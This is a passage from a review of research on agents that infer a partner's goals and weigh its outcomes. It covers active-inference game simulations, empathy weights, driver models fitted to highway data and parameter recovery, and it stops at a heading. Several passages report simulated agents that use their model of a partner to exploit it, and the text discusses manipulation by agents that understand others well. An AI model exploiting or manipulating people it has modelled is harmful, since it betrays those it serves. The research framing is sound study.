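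Mahadew and Shock ran each pairing 30 times for 5,000 turns. Two agents of this kind cooperated more than two face-value agents at an error rate of 5 percent, and about as much at 10 percent. Between 10 and 15 percent, their cooperation fell to a quarter of all turns and they scored less than the face-value agents. The agents could still tell slips from hostility, but each became hostile in response to the hostility it inferred, which made the inferences come true. Their estimate of the probability that a cooperating partner would keep intending to cooperate for five turns fell from 61 to 26 percent. Each agent also wrongly assumed that its partner responded in a fixed way, when the partner was learning too. Mahadew and Shock describe this as a form of misspecification that grows as the agents adapt to each other.

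Mahadew and Shock report that inferring intentions gives an agent a consistent advantage against Tit-for-Tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The advantage in points may be small. In the shorter runs they used to choose settings, the selected versions of the agents with and without this inference both scored 2.57 points per turn at an error rate of 10 percent and 2.37 at 15 percent. Curiosity, which comes from the information terms in expected free energy, made a larger difference. With those terms, the agent and Tit-for-Tat both cooperated on 70 percent of turns at an error rate of 10 percent. Without them, the figure never rose above 20 percent when there was noise, because the agent no longer probed how its partner would respond. This supports the claim by Da Costa and colleagues that curiosity helps an agent understand others, at least when the partner's behaviour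 is stable.

Both kinds of agent, however, learned to defect constantly against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a strategy that repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Constant defection makes this strategy alternate between cooperating and defecting. Without errors, the agent then averages 3 points per turn, as much as it would get from mutual cooperation, and its partner averages 0.5. The only difference was that the agent that inferred intentions took longer to start exploiting its partner. It preferred only higher payoffs for itself, so it used what it learned to cooperate or to exploit, whichever earned it more points.

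In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) study how confident an agent should be in its model of each partner. Their agent plays a trust game with four scripted partners. In each round it has ten points and invests up to five of them. It gains half a point for every point invested if the partner cooperates and loses the investment if the partner defects, so investing gains points on average in that round only if the chance of cooperation is above two-thirds. Each partner has a hidden type, such as "reciprocator" or "exploiter", and a hidden stance, which can be trusting, neutral or hostile. The agent knows how often each combination of type and stance cooperates (70 percent of the time for a trusting exploiter and 10 percent for a hostile one), but it has to infer which combination it is facing.

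The agent keeps a separate precision for each partner, which rises when the partner does what the agent predicted and falls when the partner surprises it. In 30 runs, this precision was closely related to how surprising a partner was (a partial correlation of −0.66) and hardly at all to the agent's payoff from that partner (0.09). A partner who reliably defects can therefore make the agent as confident as one who reliably cooperates. The agent earned 2,003 points on average, against 1,967 for a version with fixed precision, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −9 to 84.

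Shah and Pashea also made a trusting exploiter turn hostile in round 31. The agent still earned 58 points more than a version without the adjustable precision, but the confidence it had built up before the change continued to affect its choices. It could not tell that this confidence was out of date.

Neither of these agents infers what its partner wants. A type is a label for a pattern of behaviour, and an intention to defect could come from greed or from fear of being cheated. The agents can predict their partners without knowing which, so they don't have to separate beliefs from preferences. An assistant would have to, because it should reassure someone who is afraid but not someone who is greedy.

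### What the programmers supplied

| Simulation | Supplied in advance | Inferred | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston and Frith | A complete model of the song | The current place in the song | An identical active-inference agent |
| Maisto and colleagues | The maze, the possible joint goals and how positions indicate them | Which buttons the pair will press | An active-inference agent with the same or a similar model |
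| Kaufmann and colleagues | The partner's desires and a rule for how it moves | Both agents' positions | An active-inference agent with sharper or weaker senses |
| Pitliya and colleagues | The partner's goals and generative model | The partner's beliefs and next actions | An active-inference agent without theory of mind |
| Mahadew and Shock | The payoffs and the error rate | The partner's intended moves and way of responding | A copy of the agent, or a fixed strategy |
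| Shah and Pashea | How often each type cooperates in each stance, and how stances change | The partner's type and stance | A scripted program |

In the four studies published up to 2025, the partner is itself an active-inference agent, so the observer's model of it is correct or nearly correct by construction. Bayes' rule should then find the partner's goal or plan, as long as the candidates predict different behaviour. These simulations show that an agent can do the calculations on small problems and that predicting a partner is useful. They provide no evidence that people plan by minimizing expected free energy, or that the inferences would still be right if people don't. None of the six studies compares its agent with one that uses a Boltzmann-rational model of the partner, which would probably have predicted purple's move to the centre just as well.

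Scripted partners don't solve this problem if the agent knows the script's probabilities, as it does in the trust game. The observer's model was clearly wrong in only two cases. Cooperation collapsed when Mahadew and Shock's agents played copies of themselves, and the agent's confidence was slow to adjust when Shah and Pashea's exploiter suddenly turned hostile.

Unlike active-inference agents, language models are not given an explicit model of their partner. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents held 160 negotiations over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. A private table of points set each agent's preferences, so the researchers knew exactly what its partner had to infer. The agents reached a deal 96 percent of the time but identified their partner's top priority only 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.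 Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 77 percent of the deals did not include it.

Li and colleagues then gave the finished transcripts to a model that hadn't taken part, along with a points table of its own. When that table matched the partner's, the model named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6 percent of the time. With an inverted table and the same transcripts, it was right 51.6 percent of the time. The models were partly assuming that the partner shared their priorities. The songbirds use the same shortcut, but it fails here. The models' stated confidence was almost the same whether they were right about the top priority (0.537 on average) or wrong (0.520).

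## Simulations in which an agent also gives weight to its partner's outcomes

Mahadew and Shock's agent used what it learned about its partner only to earn more points for itself. To make an agent care about its partner, a programmer has to include the partner's outcomes in the score the agent uses to choose its plans.

### Robots that give way

Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents*, modelled mobile robots that take each other's outcomes into account. Each robot uses its own generative model to imagine another robot's situation and estimate that robot's expected free energy. It can then choose a route that lowers expected free energy for both of them.

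In a test with two robots, the empathic one travelled 8.2 percent further than it did under standard active inference, but the other robot's trip was 13.7 percent shorter and the two kept 25.8 percent more distance between them. The empathic robot also behaved more socially among altruistic robots than among selfish ones.

Navigation is a favourable case for this method because robots that all want to reach a destination without colliding are so alike that the "you are like me" shortcut works well, and their interests conflict only mildly. Social dilemmas are harder because each agent gains by not cooperating.

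### The empathy weight

Albarracin and colleagues study such a case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their paper appeared in February 2026, and a version from August contains corrected analyses that change several of its conclusions. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent scores its options by

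G_social = (1 − λ) × G_self + λ × G_other

G_self is the negative of the agent's expected points and G_other is the negative of its partner's, so lower values are better. When the empathy weight λ is 0, the agent considers only itself; at 0.5 it weighs both equally, and at 1 it considers only its partner. The agent also gets a bonus for gaining information about its partner. The planning method of Pitliya and colleagues also computes a partner's expected free energy, but only to predict what the partner will do.

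A short calculation explains most of the results. Let p be the probability, in the agent's forecast, that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating instead of defecting costs the agent 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, or 1 + p on average. It earns the partner 3 extra points in the first case and 4 in the second, or 4 − p on average. Leaving the information bonus aside, the advantage of cooperating in a single round is therefore

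λ × (4 − p) − (1 − λ) × (1 + p) = 5λ − p − 1

At λ = 0 this is negative for every p, so a self-interested agent that looks only one round ahead has no reason to cooperate, whatever it expects its partner to do. An agent that is certain its partner will cooperate needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate too, which means valuing the partner's points at more than two-thirds of its own. If it is certain its partner will defect, the threshold is only 0.2, because by cooperating it gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4. With these payoffs, the agent is more willing to cooperate with partners it expects to defect, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

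### Forecasting the partner's moves

The agent forecasts its partner's moves with a particle filter, a set of hypotheses ("particles") with weights that add up to one. Each particle is a guess at four of the partner's traits: general tendency to cooperate, sensitivity to past moves, precision, and empathy weight. After every round, the agent multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that particle assigned to the partner's actual move.

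Suppose there are only two particles with equal weights, one predicting cooperation with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The overall forecast of cooperation is 0.55. If the partner defects, the first particle's weight falls to 0.11 and the second's rises to 0.89. If the particles' predictions stay the same, the next forecast is 0.28.

Early in a game the weights are spread over many particles that disagree, and the forecast isn't worth much. Albarracin and colleagues therefore add a reliability gate:

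forecast = r × (particle forecast) + (1 − r) × (default forecast)

The reliability r is close to 1 when a few particles hold most of the weight and close to 0 when the weight is evenly spread. In the February version, the default forecast is that the partner will pick the move that earns it more points, given how often the agent has cooperated so far. Defecting always earns more in a single round, so the default forecast is defection.

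The gate is a sensible protection against acting on too little evidence, but it gives little protection against misspecification because it measures how concentrated the weights are, not whether the forecast is right. If no particle describes the partner correctly, the weight will usually still concentrate on the least inaccurate one, and r will rise.

The filter also can't fully separate the partner's traits. The February formula adds the partner's tendency to cooperate to the effect of its empathy weight, so a partner that cares about the agent can behave identically to one that cooperates out of habit.

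### How much concern cooperation requires

In the August version, two agents with the same empathy weight λ both cooperated in 19.5 percent of rounds at λ = 0.3, 82.9 percent at 0.5 and 99.1 percent at 0.7. The February figures were much higher at the lower weights. The formula for the advantage of cooperating may explain the difference. The table compares the published figures with the formula's predictions at a precision of 4, the value Albarracin and colleagues use in their analytical treatment.

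| Empathy weight of both agents | February result | Formula, if each agent is sure the other will defect | August result | Formula, if each agent forecasts the other correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78.2% | 77.6% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The February agents behaved almost exactly as if they always expected betrayal, as the default forecast would lead them to. Many of them cooperated at λ = 0.3 because an agent gives up little by helping a defector. The August figures are close to those of agents that know roughly what their partner will do, which need more concern for their partner before they cooperate. So the first version made cooperation look easier than it is, apparently because its agents had a poor theory of mind.

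Albarracin and colleagues calculate that cooperation rises most steeply at a λ of about 0.45, if the two agents' choices are treated as independent. In the February version of their paper, they called the change a sharp phase transition, like water freezing. For the August version, they ran games of 200, 350 and 500 rounds and found that the statistical irregularity around the threshold shrank as the games got longer, whereas in a true phase transition it would have persisted. They now describe the change as steep but continuous. They also stress that the threshold has no single value, because it depends on the partner's empathy weight as well as the agent's.

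Pairs with high empathy weights also recover quickly when one of them defects by chance. In the formula, a defection lowers p, and a lower p makes cooperating more attractive to an agent that looks one round ahead. The February version compared this recovery to apology and forgiveness, but the formula explains it more simply, since the defection never counts against the partner.

### Knowing that the partner will defect

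Albarracin and colleagues tested prediction and concern separately. An agent with the full particle filter did not cooperate when its empathy weight (λ) was zero, but it did when they made the weight positive and left the filter unchanged. The first result was inevitable for an agent planning one round ahead, because defecting gives it a better outcome in that round whatever it predicts its partner will do. That result therefore illustrates the structure of the game more than it tests a hypothesis about minds.

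A second test paired an empathic agent with one that always defects. The empathic agent predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but cooperated anyway, earning 0 points per round while the defector earned 5. Cooperating was correct by the agent's own score, because any λ above 0.2 favours cooperation with a partner that is certain to defect. Nothing in the score lowers λ when the partner takes advantage, so predicting the defections did not change the agent's goal.

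Between these extremes, learning about the partner made only a small difference. In the February version, it slightly reduced cooperation, for example from 45.0 to 43.2 percent at λ = 0.2. The explanation given was that a partner known to be cooperative is more tempting to exploit. In the August version, learning modestly increased cooperation near the threshold. Weakly empathic agents mostly defected even against a cooperative partner in both versions, so this finding is more reliable.

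Albarracin and colleagues compare the pattern to the way some people understand others well and use that understanding to manipulate them. They draw a "coarse formal analogy" with psychopathy, though the analogy doesn't explain the disorder.

### Planning further ahead

The two versions differ most on planning. The February version reported that agents planning three rounds ahead cooperated less than agents planning one round ahead, with mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 falling from 78.2 to 59.7 percent. It drew the lesson for AI alignment that a more capable planner may become less cooperative unless its concern for others also grows.

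Part of that effect was an artefact of the scoring. The agents averaged a plan's score over its rounds, so in a three-round plan a 1-point difference in the first round changed the score by only a third of a point. As the August version notes, dividing by the number of rounds acts as noise in the decision and has nothing to do with foresight. The February data fit this explanation. Two agents that choose at random both cooperate in 25 percent of rounds, and longer planning moved the results towards that figure from above and below. At λ = 0.1 cooperation rose from 1.4 to 3.8 percent, at 0.2 it stayed at about 26 percent, and at 0.3 and above it fell.

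In the August version, longer planning still slightly lowers cooperation near the threshold when two of these agents play each other. Each agent's model of its partner predicts that the partner will respond little to what the agent does now. A longer plan therefore repeats the temptation to defect without adding any later reward for cooperating.

The same planner raised its cooperation from 47.0 to 94.7 percent against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Planning ahead can favor cooperation even for an agent with no concern for its partner. Suppose tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and the agent plans two rounds. Defecting twice earns 5 points and then 1, for a total of 6, while cooperating and then defecting earns 3 and then 5, for a total of 8. An agent that looks only one round ahead compares 5 with 3 and defects.

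Albarracin and colleagues now call planning depth "motivationally neutral", because it amplifies whatever consequences the agent's model of its partner contains. This is better supported than the February claim, and it also limits the claim that prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. Mahadew and Shock's agent gave no weight to its partner's points, yet it mostly cooperated with tit-for-tat. Prediction can produce cooperation when the partner will reciprocate and the agent plans far enough ahead to foresee it, but it gives the agent little reason to cooperate with a partner who can't retaliate.

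### The same split without active inference

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) found the same separation in agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their agents try to keep an internal energy level near a set point, as an animal does. In the simplest task, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has no other source of food. The first agent's discomfort is the negative log probability of its energy state under a preferred distribution, which assigns a probability of 0.95 to high energy and 0.05 to low energy. This is Da Costa and colleagues' definition of harm, measured against preferences alone.

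Yoshida and Man compared agents that could see the partner's energy level with agents whose own discomfort included half of the partner's. Agents that could only see the partner's energy level did not help. Agents that only shared the partner's discomfort did help, but they passed food indiscriminately. Agents with both features passed food more often when the partner was low on energy.

In a harder version, the agent had to carry the food along a row of five cells and work out the partner's energy from an outward expression. It first learned to read its own expressions and then applied this to the partner. This worked because both agents expressed energy in exactly the same way.

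| What the agent could do | Average survival of the pair, in steps |
|---|---|
| See the partner's expression, without sharing its discomfort | 356 |
| Share the discomfort it inferred, without otherwise using the expression | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625 |

The averages in the last two rows have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the clear result is the gap between them and the first row. When Yoshida and Man left out the training in reading expressions, the agent with both abilities kept the pair alive for only 1,125 steps, so an agent that gives weight to its partner's outcomes is much less useful if it misreads the partner.

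They call the shared discomfort affective empathy, but in the program it is a weighted sum like the one in G_social. The weight of one half, which they also set by hand, corresponds to a λ of one third.

Albarracin and colleagues accept that other Bayesian designs would also separate predicting a partner from caring about its outcomes. In their view, active inference adds a common objective that covers beliefs about others, preferences, planning and the value of information. Without the information bonus, their agent is Boltzmann-rational, with a reward that combines its own points and its partner's.

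In these games, the curiosity bonus also has little effect when the agent plans only one round ahead. The players move simultaneously, so if the forecast depends only on past moves, the partner's next move is equally informative whether the agent cooperates or defects. The bonus can affect the choice only when the agent plans far enough ahead to see how its partner responds. It affected the choices of Mahadew and Shock's agent, so it may be useful in richer settings, but the results on empathy don't depend on it.

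### From a payoff table to a person

These simulations show that an agent will act for its partner's benefit if the programmer specifies what benefits the partner and how much weight the agent gives that benefit. They don't show that an empathic AI system would be aligned, because how to specify either one is an open problem when the partner is a person.

The agent in the prisoner's dilemma reads its partner's payoffs from a table, so it doesn't have to infer what the partner wants. Its particle filter infers only how the partner tends to behave, so the agent can't be misled by confusing the partner's beliefs and preferences. An agent that has to infer a person's preferences can make this mistake, and a higher empathy weight can make the effects worse.

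An assistant is helping the person who loves a café but skips it because they expect it to be closed. The assistant knows the café is open but wrongly believes the person only mildly likes it. It estimates that the person would be 0.5 better off at the alternative, while the café is 0.3 more convenient for the assistant itself. At λ = 0.3, its own convenience counts for 0.21 and the person's supposed benefit for 0.15, so it picks the café, which happens to be right. At λ = 0.7, the figures are 0.09 and 0.35, so the assistant, which now gives more weight to the person's outcomes, takes them to the alternative, where they are 7 worse off.

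The empathy weight λ also has meaning only relative to the units in which the system measures each side's outcomes. In the game, both players' payoffs are in the same points. If the designer recorded the partner's payoffs in units a tenth of the size, those numbers would be ten times as large, and the λ needed to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate would fall from 0.4 to 0.06. Nobody has a common unit for an AI system's outcomes and a person's. The harm numbers for the two people at lunch had the same problem.

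Albarracin and colleagues also say that, because λ comes from outside the model, the simulations can show what concern for others does but not what produces it. They are working on agents that adjust λ according to their own resources, and they suggest that an agent could also lower λ when a partner exploits it and raise λ when a partner reciprocates. They warn that these adjustments wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent that learns when modelling others is useful could also use that knowledge to exploit them.

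An adjustable weight would protect the agent that earned nothing against the defector, but it works better between equals than between an assistant and its user. A patient with dementia may give a care robot nothing in return, and a frightened person may treat it badly. If the robot took either for a defector, it would care less about the people who most need its help. A fixed weight avoids this, but a user could then exploit the system at other people's expense. Albarracin and colleagues want an agent whose concern persists while it regulates how it acts on that concern, but they have not yet built one.

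None of these studies had human participants. Albarracin and colleagues propose games between people and AI systems to test whether empathic agents improve trust, satisfaction and coordination. If the players cared only about points, an agent in such a game could still read their payoffs from a table. To act on people's behalf outside a game, it would need a model of how they choose that fits their recorded behaviour.

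## Active-inference models fitted to recorded human behaviour

Drone footage of highways provides plenty of recorded human behaviour. Researchers can work out from it roughly what each driver saw and how hard they braked. Developers of automated vehicles want realistic simulated drivers to test their systems against, and active inference appeals to some of them because it separates what a driver believes about traffic from what the driver wants. If this separation works for drivers, an AI system might use the same method to learn other people's preferences.

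### Estimating a driver's model

Wei, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *World Model Learning from Demonstrations with Active Inference*, assume that each recorded driver is an active-inference agent and look for the generative model that best explains the driver's actions. The unknown parameters are the numbers in A and B (beliefs about traffic) and in C (preferences). The computer finds them by repeating five steps:

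1. Choose values for all the parameters.
2. Feed the recorded observations and actions through Bayes' rule, using A and B, to calculate what the driver would have believed at each moment.
3. Calculate the expected free energy of each possible action from those beliefs, and from that the best policy, which gives every action a probability.
4. Look up the probability that the policy gave to the action the driver really took. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all moments and drivers.
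5. Adjust the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the total, and go back to step 2.

The total in step 4 is the log-likelihood. If a driver braked gently when the policy gave gentle braking a probability of 0.5, that moment adds −0.69 to the total. With parameters that gave it a probability of only 0.1, the same moment would add −2.30, so the procedure moves away from those parameters.

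The hidden states in this model are 30 abstract categories without labels. They don't have to match anything real as long as they help explain the actions, so researchers can interpret a state only by looking at the observations the fitted model predicts for that state.

Two simplifications also limit what we can learn from the fit. Wei and colleagues fix the precision at 1, so a driver who steers erratically will look like one who cares little about the outcome. They calculate policies as if the driver will know the true hidden state one step later, which makes the calculation manageable but gives the simulated driver little reason to plan actions that gather information.

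### When noise looks like dislike

The fitted models predicted drivers' accelerations with an average error of 0.11 to 0.14 m/s², compared with 0.08 m/s² for a neural network trained to imitate the drivers. Wei and colleagues then had the models drive behind recorded cars in a simulator. Most followed the car ahead sensibly and none hit it, but some left the lane and never returned, straying as far as 15 metres from its centre.

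The cause lay in how the fitted model scored states. For a driver who knows that an action leads to state s, the expected free energy of the next step is

G = −ln C(s) + H( p(o|s) )

A state can therefore score badly because the driver dislikes it or because observations there are noisy. If observations follow a normal distribution, doubling their standard deviation adds ln 2 (0.69) nats to the second term. If five independent quantities are all twice as noisy in a state, its score is 3.47 nats worse, the same as if the driver liked the state 32 times less.

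Drivers in the recordings rarely left their lane. The fitting procedure could account for this by making off-lane states undesirable or by making observations in those states noisy. The recordings contained almost no data on what drivers observe off-lane, so they could not rule out the noisy version. Wei and colleagues found that a state's desirability in the fitted model depended more on its observation variance than on its distance from the preferred states.

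The "preferences" an observer would infer from this model's behaviour are therefore partly artefacts. An assistant that relied on them would steer people away from unclear views instead of keeping them on the road. The fitted B was also wrong, because it contained few routes from bad states back to good ones. A simulated driver that had left the lane therefore had little reason to expect that steering back would help.

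Wei and colleagues also tried scoring plans by the preferences alone. The fitted B then no longer had this sharp division between good and bad states, so their conclusions about drivers' beliefs depended on the planning rule they assumed.

Research on steering suggests that people watch a near point on the road and a far point, such as the car ahead. Wei and colleagues gave some models the directions of both points, with the near point set at the lane centre 30 metres ahead. They gave other models the distances to the lane's left and right edges. The models given the two points strayed noticeably less, although both groups had similar errors in predicting accelerations. For the imitation network, switching to the two points raised the error from 0.08 to 0.135.

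Wei and colleagues call this a partial remedy. The two points make a simulated driver less likely to enter a badly modelled state, but they don't correct the model of that state. Prediction error did not reveal the problem, since models with similar errors drove very differently.

### Keeping a distance

A later study, *An Active Inference Model of Car Following* (Wei, McDonald and colleagues, 2023), models the simpler task of following the car ahead without changing lanes. Wei and colleagues revised it in 2025. The data come from a 175-metre stretch of highway in China and include 1,254 trajectories from lanes with dense traffic. These last about 14 seconds on average, giving some 175,000 moments at ten per second. The researchers fitted the models to 70 percent of these trajectories and tested them on the rest and on another 290 from lanes with faster, sparser traffic.

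They compared the active-inference model with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that traffic simulators use to compute acceleration from speed and distance, and with two imitation networks. The simple network uses only the current observation, while the recurrent network also uses earlier observations. The table gives the revised version's rankings for dense traffic.

| Model | Number of parameters | Rank for predicting the next acceleration | Rank for reproducing drivers' paths in simulation |
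|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 7,670 | 1 | 2 |
| Recurrent network | 6,465 | 2 | 4 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple network | 4,125 | 4 | 1 |

In sparse traffic, the active-inference model predicted accelerations about as well as the networks and much better than the formula, which is a good result for a model whose parts researchers can inspect. But the simple network was the worst at predicting the next acceleration and the best at reproducing whole paths, so a model's accuracy on one measure is weak evidence of its accuracy on the other. The rankings also use only the middle half of the test results, and including the rest would raise the active-inference model's average path error by about a metre.

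In simulation, the formula never caused a collision, but the active-inference model sometimes did in dense traffic. Its collision rate varied considerably with the random starting values of the fit. In one crash that Wei and colleagues examined, the simulated driver began to brake correctly, but its beliefs stopped responding as the car ahead grew larger in view. The recordings contained no crashes, so the model could not learn from them what the last seconds before a crash look like.

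### The accuracy prior

In the first version, Wei and colleagues write that the parameters are "fundamentally unidentifiable". They give the example of a driver who wants a small gap and one who believes the gap will soon grow. Suppose one driver wants a gap of 15 metres and expects the car ahead to keep its speed, while another wants 25 metres and expects the car ahead to pull away by 10 metres. Both hold their speed at a gap of 15 metres, so the five steps above can't distinguish them.

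To choose between such explanations, the researchers turned the assumption that drivers' beliefs are reasonably accurate into a prior:

P(A, B) ∝ exp( λ × log-likelihood of the recorded observations under A and B )

This λ is unrelated to the empathy weight. If cars in the recordings usually keep their speed, the prior favours the driver who expects that, and the resulting estimate is that people want 15 metres. A separate penalty on large observation variances prevents the fault in the workshop model from returning.

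As with rational expectations at the café, the estimated preferences will be wrong if people's beliefs are wrong. If real drivers tend to be too optimistic about the car ahead, an automated car trained this way would keep 15 metres behind it when its passenger wanted 25. Wei and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 for λ and chose 1 as the best compromise between an accurate world model and good predictions of behaviour, but neither criterion measures whether the preferences are right.

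According to the fitted model, drivers most prefer a gap of 18 metres, with both cars at the same speed. Wei and colleagues note that this fits a theory that drivers seek situations where the risk of a crash is manageable. It also fits the recordings, in which drivers with such gaps tend to accelerate or brake only gently. This gentle driving is weak evidence of a preference, because drivers in dense traffic may settle for the gap that other cars leave them. The 18-metre figure also depends on both A and C, since the researchers had to translate preferences over abstract states into preferences over distances.

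One test in the first version comes closer to checking the preferences separately. Wei and colleagues kept the fitted preferences but replaced the fitted world model with simple physics, in which the car ahead keeps a steady speed. If the preferences were right, a planner with accurate physics should drive safely and much like a person. The new planner avoided every crash in the test scenarios, so faulty beliefs had probably caused the original planner's crashes. But the new planner strayed far from the human paths more often than the original did. Wei and colleagues suspect this is because the physics left out the unpredictability of the car ahead. Another possibility is that the fitted preferences reproduced human driving only together with the beliefs fitted alongside them.

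### The seconds before a crash

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) models situations that the highway recordings lack. The simulated driver predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle and expects it to follow the rules of the road until it breaks them. The driver keeps to its current plan until its accumulated surprise reaches a threshold, then samples new plans and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy.

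Schumann and colleagues compared this model with human behaviour in three situations. For a car ahead that brakes suddenly, they used published summaries of how fast and how hard people brake. For an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane, they used a British simulator study with 21 or 22 people for each of three angles of approach. For a car that turns into the driver's path at a junction, they used a Canadian simulator study, taking 26 first reactions for each of two variants.

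They tuned the model on the first two situations and left it unchanged for the junction, where its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. It also reproduced the pattern of collisions, which were rare when the other car had been waiting at the line and common when it drove straight through. These predictions are much better evidence for the model than a close fit to the data used for tuning. The match was worse when the oncoming car drifted only slightly into the lane, where the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

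Most people crashed at the middle angle of approach. The simulated driver crashed there in 82.3 percent of runs despite a strong preference against collisions, because it couldn't tell where the other car would go and considered only a limited number of plans. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many, the figure fell to 51.6 percent. Uncertain beliefs and limited computation are a far more plausible explanation for the human crashes than indifference to crashing, which an observer that assumed perfect planning might infer.

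Schumann and colleagues did not, however, infer the dislike of collisions from behaviour. They list 26 main parameters, of which they took 12 from earlier work and tuned 13 by hand. The hand-tuned parameters include most of the preferences:

| Outcome | Log preference |
|---|---|
| Driving on a lane boundary or in the opposite lane | −1,000 |
| A collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second | −10,000 |
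| Leaving the road | −15,000 |

Taken literally, these penalties mean that drivers dislike leaving the road more than having a serious crash. The comparison is only rough because the penalties add up over the steps of a plan, but none of them should be treated as a measurement of what drivers want.

Schumann and colleagues varied one tuned parameter at a time and checked how the fit changed. This shows which parameters matter but not whether two of them can compensate for each other, and in this model some can. Surprise builds up at a rate equal to the shortfall in preference times a constant. Doubling every log preference and halving the constant would leave the timing of each reaction unchanged, and would affect the ranking of plans only through the information term. Even a perfect fit would therefore show only how bad one outcome is relative to another.

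When Schumann and colleagues removed the information term, only reaction times to the braking car changed significantly. The term had a larger effect in separate simulations with limited visibility. They acknowledge that without it, their model resembles an established method from control engineering. Removing the gradual build-up of surprise made the simulated driver react far too quickly in every situation. The human data therefore support the model's account of perception and timing more than they support expected free energy.

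### Recovering known parameters

Researchers in psychiatry have studied more directly whether a fit can separate preferences, precision and beliefs. In computational phenotyping, they describe a person by the parameters that best explain that person's choices in a task. *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, for example, fits an active-inference model to people's eye movements to estimate their prior beliefs. Researchers hope to find that patients with similar symptoms have different parameters and so need different treatment.

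Nobody knows a real person's true parameters, so researchers test the fitting method on simulated people whose parameters they choose, and check whether it returns the same values. This is called parameter recovery.

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* (Schwartenbeck and Friston, 2016) works through an example in which simulated subjects each made 128 attempts at a T-shaped maze like the one described earlier. The procedure estimated how strongly each subject preferred the reward and a parameter that governs precision. It accurately recovered the difference between two groups of eight subjects whose precision parameter differed by a quarter. The individual estimates were somewhat too close to the prior mean, as Bayesian estimates usually are.

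The cue in the maze helps separate precision from strength of preference. Suppose that one person has a precision of 1 and prefers a reward to no reward by 4 nats, and that another has a precision of 2 and a preference of 2 nats. If both know which arm holds the reward, each picks that arm 98 percent of the time. If they instead choose between two plans that differ only in that one yields ln 2 nats of information, the first person picks the informative plan 67 percent of the time and the second picks it 80 percent of the time.

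Fitting an active-inference model to someone's behaviour gives reliable estimates of their precision and preferences only if they value information in the way the theory assumes. If a person looks at a cue just because it helps them find the reward, the fit will still produce both estimates, but they may be wrong.

Preferences are also hard to distinguish from habits. *Cognitive effort and active inference* simulates the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. Most people have a strong habit of reading the word instead. The 25 simulated subjects differed in the strength of that habit and of their preference for being correct. Several combinations produced the same accuracy and reaction times, because a weak habit with a weak preference can look like a strong habit with a strong preference. A prior over the parameters makes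 the fitting procedure give a single answer, but the paper notes that this isn't always the combination that produced the data. People who never make a mistake reveal hardly anything about either parameter.

The two combinations call for different help from an assistant. Someone who keeps making the same mistake despite strongly wanting to get it right might welcome a reminder, but a reminder would only annoy someone who doesn't care.

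Model comparison can also select the wrong model. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) simulates 23 data sets with each of several models of a planning task, then checks which model fits each set best. A simpler version of the active-inference model often fitted the full model's data best. The procedure was modestly more accurate for data from the simpler versions, and it identified a reinforcement-learning model correctly every time. The paper's likely explanation for the errors is that the full model contains all the learning rules of the simpler ones, so they can produce similar behaviour.

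Models outside active inference have similar problems. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how far ahead people plan and how this varies with the situation, for 52 people in a pedestrian task and 47 in a highway task. In a recovery test, the method recovered the overall shift in planning depth in both tasks. For a measure of how closely depth depends on the situation, the rank correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.59. The test also doesn't establish whether people plan further ahead in some situations or just choose less randomly there.

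### Good predictions and wrong goals

A recovery test, like most two-agent simulations, gives the observer a correct model by design, so success doesn't show what the estimates mean for real people. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) describes a more demanding test, which also fits active-inference models to choices made by simple reinforcement learners that don't use Bayes' rule. If the models fit those choices well too, they are so flexible that a good fit to human choices isn't evidence that people reason as the theory describes.

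The driving studies show that accurate prediction isn't strong evidence that a model's preferences are right. In the workshop study, the imitation network with the smallest error predicted drivers better than a model with preferences, even though it has no goals and only maps observations to actions. Suppose a model with the right goals has a 95 percent chance of predicting actions well and a model with the wrong goals has an 80 percent chance. An observer who began with even odds should then be only 54 percent sure that the goals are right after seeing good predictions.

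Changing the situation gives better evidence, as it did with the roadworks. The physics test did this by replacing the model's beliefs and, to a lesser extent, the junction test did it by changing the traffic. Brain measurements might eventually provide a separate check on the parameters, but *Increasing the Construct Validity of Computational Phenotypes of Mental Illness* finds that most links between model parameters and brain signals are still only correlations. For now, the most direct check is an experiment in which the researchers already know what each person is trying to do.

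## Experiments with people on inferring goals

In some experiments, people watch an agent and judge what it wants, and researchers compare these judgements with the predictions of several observer models. In others, a machine or a researcher infers what a person is doing while that person plays a game, cooks or carries something with a partner. Few experiments of either kind involve active inference.

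### How people judge what others want

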